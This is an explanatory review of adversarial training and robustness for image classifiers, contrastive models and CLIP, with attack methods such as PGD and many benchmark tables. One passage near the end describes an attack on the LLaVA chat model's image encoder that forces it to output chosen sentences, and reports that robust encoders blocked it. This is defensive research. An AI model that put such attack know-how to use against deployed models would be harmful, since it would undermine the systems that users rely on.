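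The drop also doesn't occur at every scale. Fan and colleagues found that DINOv2-style models trained on two billion web images beat those trained only on ImageNet, even at classifying ImageNet. The ImageNet accuracy of the web-trained models, called Web-DINO, rose from 86.0% to 86.5% as the number of images processed in training, counting repeats, grew from two to eight billion.

Different ways of selecting images can also help with different tests. In short training runs, Siméoni and colleagues compared two selections with raw web images. Selecting images similar to chosen datasets raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.9 points and ObjectNet accuracy by 0.4, while a selection balanced across many kinds of picture raised ImageNet accuracy by 0.6 points and ObjectNet accuracy by 2.0.

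## What does adversarial training protect against, and what does it cost?

Adversarial training alters training images in ways chosen to cause mistakes, rather than at random as label-free methods do. It protects a network against small, deliberate pixel changes but usually makes it less accurate on ordinary photographs. *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) lists results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet. With ordinary training, the network classifies 76.5% of photographs correctly, but none when an attacker can change every colour value by up to 4/255. With adversarial training, it classifies 62.6% correctly without an attack and 29.2% under one.

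Larger networks and datasets have since raised both figures. The protection does not reliably extend to fog, rotation or misleading backgrounds. On degraded images, mild adversarial training reduces accuracy only slightly and can sometimes improve it, while strong adversarial training tends to reduce it.

### Why small changes can fool a network

A linear classifier is enough to show the problem, as Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) pointed out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. Suppose the classifier's weights for these values have an average absolute size of 0.001. An attacker who knows them can raise every value that has a positive weight and lower every value that has a negative one. With ε = 4/255, these changes move the output by

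$$150{,}528 \times 0.001 \times \frac{4}{255} \approx 2.4$$

This can reverse a fairly confident answer. In a choice between two classes, an output of 1.2 means a 77% probability for the right class, and lowering the output to −1.2 reduces that probability to 23%.

Random noise of the same size changes the output much less, because most of its effects cancel out. If all the weights are equally large, moving each value up or down by 4/255 at random typically changes the output by about 0.006, nearly 400 times less than the attack does.

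Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though not linear, are close enough to linear for the same thing to happen, because designers favour nearly linear components that are easy to train. They supported this with an attack, the fast gradient sign method, that treats the network as linear. It computes how the loss responds to each input value, then moves every value by ε in the direction that raises the loss. On handwritten digits, with ε at a quarter of the full brightness range, the attack made one network misclassify 89.4% of the images.

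*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption that networks behave almost linearly in the direction of an attack. Many networks consist of linear pieces, and the paper's method finds exactly where a straight line through the input space passes from one piece to the next. Lines in the direction of an attack crossed more pieces than lines in random directions, so the networks were less linear in the attack direction. The linear case shows how tiny changes to an input can add up, but it doesn't fully explain why deep networks are vulnerable.

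### The attack and the training loop

One large step is a crude way to search for the worst change to a nonlinear network. Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\right)$$

Here α is the step size, and Π moves any value that has left the allowed range back to the nearest edge of that range. Suppose a colour value starts at brightness level 100, can change by at most four levels in total, and moves three levels per step. If the gradient is positive at the first two steps, the value goes to 103 and then to 106, which the projection reduces to 104.

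Adversarial training runs this search inside the ordinary training loop:

1. Take a batch of labelled images.
2. Start from each image, or from a random point within its allowed range, and run a few steps of PGD against the current network.
3. Compute the loss on the altered images, using the original labels.
4. Adjust the weights to lower that loss.
5. Repeat with the next batch, searching for new changes against the updated network.

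PGD may miss the most damaging change to an image. To see how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at clearly different altered images with very similar losses. The researchers concluded that other gradient-based attacks were unlikely to do much better, although a few isolated and much more damaging changes could still exist. Their best networks correctly classified more than 89% of handwritten digits and 46% of CIFAR-10 images under the strongest attacks they tried. They also found that resisting attack takes a considerably larger network than classifying ordinary images does.

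In an experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues, nearly all of the protection from adversarial training came from choosing image changes that fool the network, rather than from merely altering the training images. Digit classifiers trained on images with random noise of the same maximum size as the attack still misclassified 86.2% or 90.4% of images under the fast gradient sign attack, depending on the type of noise. Classifiers trained on a mixture of clean and attacked images misclassified only 17.9%. However, the test used the same one-step attack as the training, and a stronger attack could have found more errors.

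The extra search takes a lot of computation because every step needs another forward and backward pass through the network. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) write in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* that adversarial training can take 3 to 30 times as long as ordinary training. They reduced the computation by training mostly on small images with a one-step attack, then finishing with a short phase on full-size images. For a ViT-B, using three attack steps instead of one in that final phase raised accuracy under attack from 50.6% to 52.5%, but lowered clean accuracy from 75.0% to 73.0%.

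### What the limit allows

An attack limit needs a way of measuring the size of a change δ. The two most common are

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad\text{and}\qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

An L∞ (L-infinity) limit restricts the change to each colour value separately, while an L2 limit restricts the total change, so an attacker can make large changes in a few places or small ones everywhere. With colour values scaled from 0 to 1, an L2 limit of 3 allows an attacker either to change every value in a 224 by 224 image by about two brightness levels or to turn only three pixels from black to white.

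L2 and L∞ limits can't be compared directly by their numbers. Changing every value in an image by 4/255, which an L∞ limit of 4/255 allows, gives an L2 size of about 6.1. That exceeds an L2 limit of 3, even though 3 is a much larger number than 4/255.

Training against one kind of change gives partial protection against others. Wang, Li and colleagues tested networks trained only under an L∞ limit. One convolutional network, RobArch-L, correctly classified 48.9% of images at an L∞ limit of 4/255 and 39.5% at an L2 limit of 2, but only 14.7% at an L1 limit of 75. An L1 limit caps the sum of the absolute changes, so an attacker can change a few values by a large amount.

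Adversarial training can also protect against attacks stronger than those used in training. Wang, Luo and colleagues attacked several ResNet-50 networks with perturbations limited to an L2 size of 2, using 611 photographs that every network in the group had classified correctly beforehand.

| L2 limit in training | Still correct under attack (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.0 |
| 0.1 | 7.0 |
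| 0.25 | 24.9 |
| 0.5 | 54.7 |
| 1.0 | 71.2 |

All of these training limits are below the test limit, yet each increase helped a great deal. The percentages overstate robustness, because the selection leaves out hard photographs and the attack was a single run of PGD. Defending a model is harder when attackers can choose among very different kinds of change. *Auto-ART* (2026) describes a benchmark of 16 models and nine attack types at 20 strengths, in which accuracy under the worst attack fell below random guessing.

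### The best results on ImageNet

Measured robustness depends on the attack as well as the network. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports that one adversarially trained wide ResNet had 48.4% accuracy under 100 steps of PGD and 42.4% under AutoAttack, the usual standard. AutoAttack combines four attacks (*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*, 2026). Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one looks for the nearest boundary between classes, and one searches at random without using gradients. This variety helps to expose defences that only make the gradients useless to an attacker.

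The highest published ImageNet accuracy under attack appears to be from Wang, Li and colleagues in 2024. Their largest model, with about a billion parameters, correctly classifies 83.9% of ordinary photographs and 71.0% under AutoAttack at an L∞ limit of 4/255. It also reaches 70.4% at an L2 limit of 2 and 46.7% at an L1 limit of 75, although training used only L∞ changes.

Their smaller ViT-H reaches 69.8% under the same L∞ attack. The best result from any other group is less certain. Bunzel (2026) reports 62.1% in *VanillaBench* for a Swin-L transformer with MeanSparse, an addition that suppresses small variations in a trained network's features. Wang, Luo and colleagues report 58.9% for the same model. The lower figure may come from a stronger attack. For a CIFAR-10 model with MeanSparse, the public leaderboard RobustBench lists 75.3% under AutoAttack but 73.1% as the best known figure,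 after an attack adapted to the defence. If the lower ImageNet figure is right, MeanSparse adds little or no robustness, since Wang, Li and colleagues list 59.6% for an adversarially trained Swin-L without it.

Wang, Li and colleagues also varied network size and training data. The figures below are accuracies (%), with PGD rather than AutoAttack as the attack.

| Network | Training images | Clean | Under attack |
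|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | ImageNet | 73.0 | 52.5 |
| ViT-L | ImageNet | 74.8 | 54.7 |
| ViT-L | ImageNet-21k added, same training length | 75.8 | 56.1 |
| ViT-L | ImageNet-21k added, longer training | 77.2 | 58.3 |
| ViT-L | 400 million web images added | 80.5 | 62.2 |
| ViT-H | over a billion web images added | 83.3 | 68.2 |

Switching from ImageNet to the larger ImageNet-21k at the same training length best isolates the effect of data. It improved clean accuracy by 1.0 point and accuracy under attack by 1.4 points. The later gains also involve longer training or a larger network. The web images have captions instead of class labels, so those runs combined adversarial training with a language-image loss, and the record result can't be attributed to adversarial training on labels alone.

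### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Bunzel compared 30 adversarially trained ImageNet models with ordinary networks of the same architecture. The adversarially trained models were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate on clean images. The largest loss was 20.5 points, and one model was 0.4 points more accurate than its ordinary counterpart. For many of the ordinary networks, Bunzel used accuracies from their original training recipes rather than improved later ones, which probably makes the loss in accuracy look smaller than it is.

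*A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) provides a closer comparison. It reports on three sizes of the XCiT transformer, with ordinary training as a control for its adversarial recipe. The table compares the controls' accuracies with those that Wang, Luo and colleagues list for the adversarially trained versions.

| Network | Clean, ordinary training (%) | Clean, adversarial training (%) | AutoAttack, adversarial training (%) |
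|---|---|---|---|
| XCiT-S12 | 80.4 | 72.3 | 41.8 |
| XCiT-M12 | 81.7 | 74.0 | 45.2 |
| XCiT-L12 | 82.7 | 73.8 | 47.6 |

Adversarial training cost these networks about eight or nine points, roughly a tenth of their clean accuracy.

Adversarial training does not always reduce accuracy on clean images. In Goodfellow and colleagues' work, it lowered a digit classifier's error on clean images from 0.94% to 0.84%. *RobustART* (2021) reports that a mild form of adversarial training, with ε = 0.5/255 in one of its experiments, raised clean accuracy for transformers and MLP-Mixers (another design that works on image patches) but lowered it for convolutional networks.

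### Non-robust features

One explanation is that small changes fool networks because ordinary training teaches them to use patterns that are faint but genuinely informative. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues proposed this in 2019 in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They treat a feature as any function *f* that turns an image into a number. For two classes, labelled *y* = 1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label. It is robustly useful if this remains true after the worst allowed change:

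$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,] > 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}\left[\,\min_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} y\,f(x+\delta)\right] > 0$$

A non-robust feature helps predict the label on ordinary images but not on attacked ones. Standard cross-entropy training rewards a network for using such a feature because the training images contain no attacks. Adversarial training removes that reward by training the network on attacked images.

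Their main experiment tested whether such features really predict the class:

1. Take a CIFAR-10 photograph, for example of a dog, and choose another class at random, such as cat.
2. Make a small change that causes an ordinary network to classify the photograph as a cat.
3. Label the altered photograph "cat", although a person would still see a dog.
4. Train a new network from scratch on a whole dataset of such images.
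5. Test it on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

The new network classified 63.3% of the test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. The objects a person would see in the training images had no systematic relation to the labels, so the network must have learned patterns from the small changes that also help classify ordinary photographs. Accuracy was still 43.7% in a harder version, where each image was labelled with the class after its own in the list, so the visible objects were consistently paired with the wrong label.

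The journal *Distill* published several replies that year. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial images that fooled a network, but a new network trained on them learned nothing useful about the classes, so some adversarial examples are just bugs. Gabriel Goh showed that the changes in the random-label version also altered robust features slightly, which could account for part of the 63.3%. The version with systematically shifted labels does not have this problem. Eric Wallace found that a network can learn a fair amount from another network's mistakes on unaltered images, so a trained network's wrong labels can pass on some of what it has learned even without an attack.

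Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed every adversarial example comes from a useful feature. Their experiment supports the narrower claim that many do, and the shifted-label result is the strongest evidence for it. That claim would also explain why an image that fools one network often fools another, since networks trained on similar data can learn the same faint patterns.

### Is the cost unavoidable?

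If some informative features are non-robust, a model that stops using them should lose accuracy. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues proved this for an artificial task in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, published in 2019. Each example has a label of 1 or −1, one strong feature and many weak ones. The strong feature equals the label 95% of the time and its negative otherwise. The weak features are almost pure noise, with averages shifted slightly towards the label.

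With 10,000 weak features, a noise level of 1 and a shift of 0.03, each weak feature alone gives the right answer about 51% of the time, while a classifier that averages them all is right 99.9% of the time. But an attacker who moves every weak feature by 0.06 reverses the shift, and that classifier is then right only about 0.1% of the time. The strong feature is far too large for this attack to reverse, so a classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

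No classifier can do well in both situations. To exceed 95% accuracy, it must trust the weak features in many of the cases where they disagree with the strong one. The attack makes most examples look like those cases, but now the weak features are wrong. Tsipras and colleagues prove that a classifier with ordinary accuracy 1 − *d*, where the strong feature is right with probability *p*, has an accuracy under attack of at most

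$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,d$$

In this example, a classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy can reach at most 19% accuracy on adversarial inputs. More training data would not raise this limit, because the conflict between the two kinds of accuracy is part of the task itself.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues argued in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) that photographs are unlike the artificial task, in which an attack can make examples of different classes indistinguishable. They measured the distances between images of different classes in several standard datasets and found that they were more than twice the usual attack limit. The allowed ranges around two such images do not overlap, so a classifier that is both accurate and robust can exist for these datasets.

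Training may not be able to find such a classifier, even though it exists. In the results of Wang, Li and colleagues, clean accuracy and accuracy under attack both rose with more data and larger networks, which suggests that scale brings networks closer to it. At a fixed network size and dataset, training against a stronger attack still lowered clean accuracy, though the theorem does not show that this loss is permanent.

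### Ordinary degradation and rotation

Geirhos and colleagues tested five ResNet-50 networks with different attack limits on model-vs-human. The networks come from a set that Salman, Ilyas and colleagues released in 2020. The table gives each network's accuracy, averaged over the benchmark's 17 datasets.

| L2 limit in training, ε | OOD accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 54.5 |
| 0.5 | 55.1 |
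| 1 | 54.7 |
| 3 | 53.0 |
| 5 | 50.1 |

Geirhos and colleagues conclude that stronger adversarial training makes a network more susceptible to image degradation. This fits the networks trained at ε = 3 and 5, but milder training did not lower the average score, which their summary does not make clear. The gain of 0.6 points at ε = 0.5 is too small to count as an improvement. Another ordinary ResNet-50 in the same study, trained with a different recipe, scored 55.9%.

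Mild adversarial training could give ResNet-50 networks substantial protection against attack without lowering their average accuracy on degraded images. In the test by Wang, Luo and colleagues, networks from the same set, trained at ε = 0.5 and 1, still classified 54.7% and 71.2% of the selected photographs correctly under attack.

The average combines datasets with different results. It includes images with conflicting shape and texture, on which adversarially trained networks rely more on shape. But these networks do poorly on rotated images. Geirhos and colleagues report a 50% drop in accuracy from a 90-degree rotation, which is far outside the attack limit.

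### Fine detail and broad structure

Spatial frequency, which is how quickly brightness varies across an image, helps explain which degradations become harder. Grain and sharp texture have high frequencies, while fog and gradual changes from light to dark have low ones. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019), Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues added wave patterns to test images, one frequency at a time and at a fixed overall strength, and recorded how often the network made mistakes.

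An ordinary network was sensitive to image changes at all but the lowest frequencies. Adversarial training made it much less sensitive at high frequencies but more sensitive at low ones, and training with random noise had a similar effect. Consistent with this pattern, both kinds of training improved accuracy on images corrupted by noise and many kinds of blur, but reduced it on images with fog or low contrast. For the strongest contrast corruption on CIFAR-10, adversarial training reduced accuracy from about 86% to 55%.

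A likely reason is that most of the variation in photographs is at low frequencies. Fine detail is faint, so a small attack can overwrite it, and adversarial training teaches the network to rely on broad structure. Noise then does less damage because it mainly disrupts detail the network no longer uses, but fog and low contrast disrupt the broad structure it now depends on.

This account does not explain the rotation result, because rotating an image by 90 degrees changes the direction of its patterns but not how fine or coarse they are.

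The attack limit seems to matter so much because a small limit only discourages a network from using the faintest detail, while a large one removes more of what it could use to recognise objects. In *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* (2021), Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested small limits. With a well-chosen limit, adversarial training improved accuracy and calibration on corrupted images and outperformed training with simple Gaussian noise. Networks trained on a single strength of noise became too specialised to it. When studies report that adversarial training reduces corruption robustness, the cause may therefore be a limit chosen to resist strong attacks.

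### Greater reliance on backgrounds

A feature can be robust without being relevant. A perturbation of 4/255 cannot turn a lake into a forest, so a background can be a robustly useful feature as Ilyas and colleagues define it. Adversarial training does not discourage a network from using the background, and may encourage it to do so more.

The linear case shows why. Suppose the shape of a bird and its background are equally strong signals of its class. A classifier can give shape a weight of 1 and background a weight of 0, or give each a weight of 0.5. Both versions produce the same output when the signals agree. The most that an attack can change the output is

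$$\varepsilon\sqrt{w_1^2+w_2^2}\ \text{ under an L2 limit} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \varepsilon\,(|w_1|+|w_2|)\ \text{ under an L}\infty\text{ limit}$$

Under an L2 limit, an attack can change the output by up to ε if the classifier uses only shape, but by only about 0.71ε if it uses both shape and background. Training against L2 attacks therefore favours adding the background, even if shape alone would be enough. Under an L∞ limit, the two classifiers are equally vulnerable. But if the background signal is twice as large as the shape signal, a classifier that relies on the background needs only half the weight to produce the same output, which halves the change an attack can cause.

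In 2022, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi derived the same dependence on the type of limit, this time for linear regression, in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*. They also tested 20 adversarially trained networks on five datasets, including Waterbirds and ObjectNet, and found that these networks relied on backgrounds more than their ordinarily trained counterparts. Adversarial training can therefore make a network harder to attack but more likely to fail when a familiar object appears in an unfamiliar place.

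### Better features for other tasks

Adversarially trained networks can be better starting points for other tasks than ordinary networks, despite their lower ImageNet accuracy. In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Salman and colleagues compared the two on 12 image-classification datasets. The adversarially trained networks often did better, both when only a new linear classifier was trained and when the whole network was fine-tuned. This advantage is in accuracy on ordinary images from the new task, not in resistance to attack.

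The best attack limit varied between datasets. Salman and colleagues suspected that image resolution was part of the reason, since CIFAR-10's tiny photographs contain little fine detail even after enlargement. When they shrank the other datasets' images to CIFAR-10's resolution and enlarged them again, accuracy varied with the attack limit much as it did on CIFAR-10.

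## Can contrastive and language-image models withstand adversarial attack?

Contrastive and language-image models have almost no resistance to attacks of the usual strength unless their training includes attacked images. Ordinary supervised networks also fail against these attacks, but they tend to withstand much weaker ones better than contrastive networks do. With adversarial training, the best contrastive models resist attacks on small images about as well as adversarially trained supervised models. Adversarial training has also produced robust versions of CLIP, but they lose part of the original's zero-shot ability.

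### Models trained without attacked images

An attacker can fool CLIP's zero-shot classifier by computing how each pixel affects the similarity between the image and the class descriptions, then changing the pixels until a wrong description fits best. In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) did this to a CLIP ViT-L with two of AutoAttack's four attacks. With pixel changes limited to 2/255 (L∞), accuracy fell from 74.9% to 0.0% on ImageNet, and from an average of 73.1% to 0.0% on 13 other datasets.

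DINOv2 does no better. In *Dithering Defense*, Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2026) tested a small DINOv2 encoder with a linear classifier on PascalVOC, a set of everyday photographs. Fifty steps of projected gradient descent (PGD) at 3/255 lowered its accuracy from 94.9% to 0.0%. They also attacked three sizes of DINOv2 on image retrieval, where scores of 84 to 89 out of 100 fell below 2, and the largest encoder was as vulnerable as the smallest.

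When an attack reduces every model's accuracy to zero, only weaker attacks can show a difference between training objectives. Gupta, Akhtar and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning Leads to Higher Adversarial Susceptibility*, attacked published ImageNet networks with L∞ limits of 0.25/255 and 1/255. The table shows accuracy (%). BYOL, like DINO, uses no negatives. SwAV has no explicit negatives either, but it spreads the images evenly over a set of clusters.

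| Network | Training | Clean | PGD, 0.25/255 | PGD, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | supervised | 76.7 | 28.2 | 0.7 |
| ResNet-50 | SimCLR | 69.0 | 10.9 | 0.2 |
| ResNet-50 | SwAV | 75.3 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| ResNet-50 | BYOL | 74.6 | 32.6 | 1.9 |
| ViT-B | supervised | 81.1 | 59.6 | 27.5 |
| ViT-B | MoCo-v3 | 76.7 | 39.9 | 2.4 |
| ViT-B | DINO | 78.0 | 58.0 | 14.1 |

SimCLR, SwAV and MoCo-v3 all lose much more accuracy under attack than supervised networks of the same design. BYOL and DINO roughly match their supervised counterparts at the weaker limit, but at 1/255 DINO keeps only half as much accuracy as the supervised ViT-B. Avoiding negatives therefore does not remove the whole gap.

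Because published networks differ in their training recipes, Gupta and colleagues also trained ResNet-50s on CIFAR-10 for the same number of epochs with nearly the same augmentations. Under AutoAttack at 1/255, the contrastive network trained without labels classified 13.7% of images correctly, compared with 18.6% for the cross-entropy network and 24.3% for the supervised contrastive network. Lower clean accuracy does not always explain such gaps. On a set of video clips, one contrastive network was more accurate than a supervised one without an attack (75.5% against 59.4%) but less accurate under AutoAttack (4.0% against 12.6%).

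Their explanation is that SimCLR's negatives include images of the same class, so training pushes apart even two photographs of frogs. This spreads out each class and leaves more images close to a boundary, where a small change is enough to move them across. Images from different classes were on average 1.98 times as far apart as images from the same class in the supervised contrastive network, but only 1.19 times as far apart in the label-free network.

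Gupta and colleagues tested this by removing very similar images from the negatives in the contrastive loss, since these probably belong to the same class. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 13.7% to 19.3%, which closed about half the gap to supervised contrastive training without any adversarial training. This is good evidence that such false negatives are a large part of the cause. The explanation fits the CIFAR-100 results less well, because supervised contrastive training did slightly worse under attack than cross-entropy on that dataset.

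The extra vulnerability matters little in practice. A limit of 0.25/255 is a quarter of one brightness level, and ordinary image files store only whole levels, so they could not record such a change. At 8/255, the usual limit for CIFAR-10, the supervised and label-free networks both scored 0% under PGD.

### Adversarial training without labels

An attack that raises the contrastive loss needs no labels, unlike the attack in ordinary adversarial training. Kim, Tack and Hwang (2020), in *Adversarial Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning*, used this to build RoCL (Robust Contrastive Learning), which works as follows:

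1. Take a batch of unlabelled images and make two augmented copies of each, *t*(*x*) and *t′*(*x*), as in SimCLR.
2. Attack the first copy. Run PGD to find a change, of at most 8/255 per colour value, that raises the contrastive loss as much as possible. The positive is *t′*(*x*), and the negatives are copies of other images. The result is the attacked copy, $t(x)^{\text{adv}}$.
3. Compute the contrastive loss for *t*(*x*) with two positives, *t′*(*x*) and the attacked copy.
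4. Compute it again for the attacked copy, with *t′*(*x*) as the positive. Multiply this by a constant λ and add it to the first loss.
5. Adjust the encoder and projection head to lower the total, then repeat with the next batch.

With the positives in braces and the negatives left out, the total loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{con}}\big(t(x), \{t'(x),\, t(x)^{\text{adv}}\}\big) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}}\big(t(x)^{\text{adv}}, \{t'(x)\}\big)$$

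In the earlier SimCLR example, a copy with similarity 0.8 to its twin and 0.2 to each of three negatives had a loss of about 0.007 at temperature 0.1. An attack that lowers its similarity to the twin to 0.3 and raises its similarity to one negative to 0.7 increases the loss to about 4.0. The network now places the attacked copy closer to a different photograph than to its twin, and the training step corrects that mistake.

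Kim and colleagues tested the encoder with a linear probe trained on clean images. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, SimCLR had 0.6% accuracy under PGD at 8/255 and RoCL had 40.3%, close to the 44.5% of supervised adversarial training. On kinds of attack that its training had not included, RoCL did better than supervised adversarial training, for example scoring 63.8% against 59.3% at an L2 limit of 0.5.

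*Robust Pre-Training by Adversarial Contrastive Learning* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduced ACL, one of two later methods that changed the training procedure. ACL computes one contrastive loss on a clean pair and another on an attacked pair. The encoder uses the same weights for both pairs but separate normalisation statistics, because clean and attacked images produce different averages inside the network.

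*When Does Contrastive Learning Preserve Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Finetuning?* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2021) introduces AdvCL, which attacks the original image instead of a distorted crop and adds a copy containing only fine detail. AdvCL also clusters the training images by an existing encoder's representations and uses the cluster numbers as training labels.

Fan, Liu and colleagues compared the methods on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, again using a linear classifier trained on clean images. The table shows accuracy (%), and both attacks have a limit of 8/255.

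| Encoder training | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised adversarial | 79.8 | 44.4 | 42.2 |
| RoCL | 79.9 | 39.5 | 28.4 |
| ACL | 77.9 | 42.9 | 39.1 |
| AdvCL | 80.9 | 50.5 | 42.6 |

RoCL loses another 11 points when AutoAttack replaces PGD, whereas supervised adversarial training loses only two. PGD therefore made RoCL look much closer to supervised adversarial training than it was. Running PGD for longer did not reveal this, as accuracy fell by only half a point when Kim and colleagues increased the number of steps from 20 to 100. Their results on other kinds of attack may be too high for the same reason. AdvCL's six-point lead under PGD also shrinks to almost nothing under AutoAttack.

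AdvCL matches supervised adversarial training without using CIFAR-10's labels to train the encoder. It did use outside data, because its clusters came from a SimCLR encoder trained on ImageNet. But most of its improvement came from attacking the original image, which raised accuracy under PGD from 42.5% to 50.2% before the fine-detail copy was added. Leaving clustering out of the finished method lowered accuracy under PGD by only 1.6 points.

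Label-free adversarial training helps most when labels are scarce. Jiang and colleagues used ACL as a first stage, then trained the whole network adversarially with labels. With all of CIFAR-10's labels, the first stage raised accuracy under PGD from 49.4% to 52.8%. With 1% of the labels (500 images), the ACL version reached 50.7%, compared with 30.5% for an earlier method without such a first stage. Both methods used a network's guesses for the missing labels. These results come from 32-by-32-pixel images, so they don't show how well adversarial contrastive training would work at the scale of DINOv2.

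### Fine-tuning CLIP to resist attack

Two ways of making CLIP robust start from the finished model and fine-tune only its image encoder. TeCoA, which Mao and colleagues published in 2023, is adversarial training on ImageNet with CLIP's zero-shot classifier. It lowers the cross-entropy of choosing the right class text for an attacked image. FARE, from Schlarmann and colleagues, uses neither labels nor texts. It trains the encoder to give an attacked image the same representation that the original CLIP gives the clean one:

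$$L_{\text{TeCoA}} = \max_{\|z-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} -\log\frac{e^{\cos(\phi(z),\,\psi(t_y))}}{\sum_k e^{\cos(\phi(z),\,\psi(t_k))}}$$

$$L_{\text{FARE}} = \max_{\|z-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} \big\|\phi(z)-\phi_{\text{orig}}(x)\big\|_2^2$$

Here *z* is the attacked version of image *x*, φ is the encoder being trained, $\phi_{\text{orig}}$ is the original encoder, $\psi(t_k)$ is the text vector for class *k*, and *y* is the correct class.

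TeCoA arranges images around the texts of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Nothing in its loss preserves distinctions that only other texts need, such as those between car models. FARE's target doesn't depend on any list of classes. Schlarmann and colleagues prove that if a representation stays close to the original, its similarity to every possible text *t* also changes little:

$$\big|\cos(\phi(x),\psi(t))-\cos(\phi_{\text{orig}}(x),\psi(t))\big| \le \frac{2}{\|\phi_{\text{orig}}(x)\|_2}\,\big\|\phi(x)-\phi_{\text{orig}}(x)\big\|_2$$

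If the original representation has length 10 and fine-tuning moves it by 1, for example, no similarity can change by more than 0.2.

Schlarmann and colleagues fine-tuned a CLIP ViT-L with each loss for two epochs on ImageNet, which took about 0.2% as much computation as CLIP's original training. The table shows accuracy (%) on ImageNet and average accuracy on the 13 other datasets, for which the models had no training examples. The limit used in training follows each method's name.

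| Encoder | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, 4/255 | Other datasets, clean | Other datasets, 2/255 | Other datasets, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.9 | 0.0 | 73.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 80.2 | 37.3 | 60.0 | 43.6 | 27.0 |
| FARE, 2/255 | 74.2 | 16.6 | 67.0 | 43.1 | 20.5 |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 75.2 | 44.3 | 54.2 | 42.3 | 31.9 |
| FARE, 4/255 | 70.4 | 33.3 | 61.1 | 45.9 | 32.4 |

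TeCoA is better on ImageNet, whose labels it was trained on. On the other datasets, FARE keeps about seven points more clean accuracy at each training limit. With training at 4/255, FARE also leads under the weaker attack. Its half-point lead under the stronger attack comes almost entirely from a two-class set of tissue images. FARE scores about 50% on that set with or without an attack, which is no better than guessing.

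Both methods reduce CLIP's zero-shot accuracy, and the loss on some datasets is much larger than the average suggests. On car models, accuracy falls from 77.9% to 63.8% with FARE at 4/255, and to 37.9% with TeCoA. On satellite images in ten classes, it falls from 62.6% to 18.3% with FARE and 22.5% with TeCoA, and the milder FARE model reaches only 25.4%. Training on ImageNet's photographs of objects probably does little to preserve CLIP's ability to classify aerial views.

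FARE's design has a further advantage in LLaVA, a chat model that uses CLIP's image encoder. Schlarmann and colleagues replaced that encoder with robust ones without retraining the rest of LLaVA. They then tried to make LLaVA output a chosen sentence, testing six sentences on 25 images each. At 2/255, the attack worked every time with the original CLIP and never with a robust encoder. On ordinary images, LLaVA's average score for captions and questions fell from 76.2 to 65.0 with FARE at 4/255, and to 55.2 with TeCoA. Attack strength mattered here too, since attacks with 500 search steps succeeded far less often than those with 10,000.

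### Later robust CLIP models

Later methods try to recover more clean accuracy or add more resistance to attack, but they are hard to rank because their training data and settings differ. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) notes that the original TeCoA trained with only two PGD steps at 1/255, and that the ten-step version from Schlarmann and colleagues works better. Comparisons that use the original TeCoA therefore favour the newer method.

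*Text-Guided Attention is All You Need for Zero-Shot Robustness in Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports that its method, TGA-ZSR, is 23.8 points more accurate than FARE under attack and 3.4 points less accurate on clean images. But TGA-ZSR was trained on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of 100,000 small images, and *Quality Text, Robust Vision* reports that the same setup performs worse on full ImageNet.

The text used in fine-tuning can also come from captions instead of class labels. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) fine-tunes on CC3M, which has about three million image-caption pairs. In its comparison of eight robust CLIP models, its own method, TRAG, had the highest clean accuracy on most tests.

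Wang, Luo and colleagues compare models without choosing an attack, by measuring how closely the pixels that most affect each model's output follow the edges in the image. They expect a closer match in robust models. Across 38 classifiers and vision-language models, this measure ranked about 84% of pairs of models in the same order as tests with PGD or AutoAttack did, compared with 50% for guessing. It is useful for a first screening, but it doesn't show how many images a model would still get right under attack.

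Fine-tuning a finished CLIP also takes much less compute than including attacks in large-scale training. But Wang, Li and colleagues trained a ViT-L adversarially with 400 million captioned web images, and it was about 5 points more accurate than TeCoA's ViT-L on clean ImageNet photographs and 18 points more accurate under attack. The comparison is loose because the attacks and training recipes differ, but it suggests that much of the weakness of robust CLIP models comes from the short fine-tuning rather than from the language-image objective.

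### Robust CLIP on unaltered images

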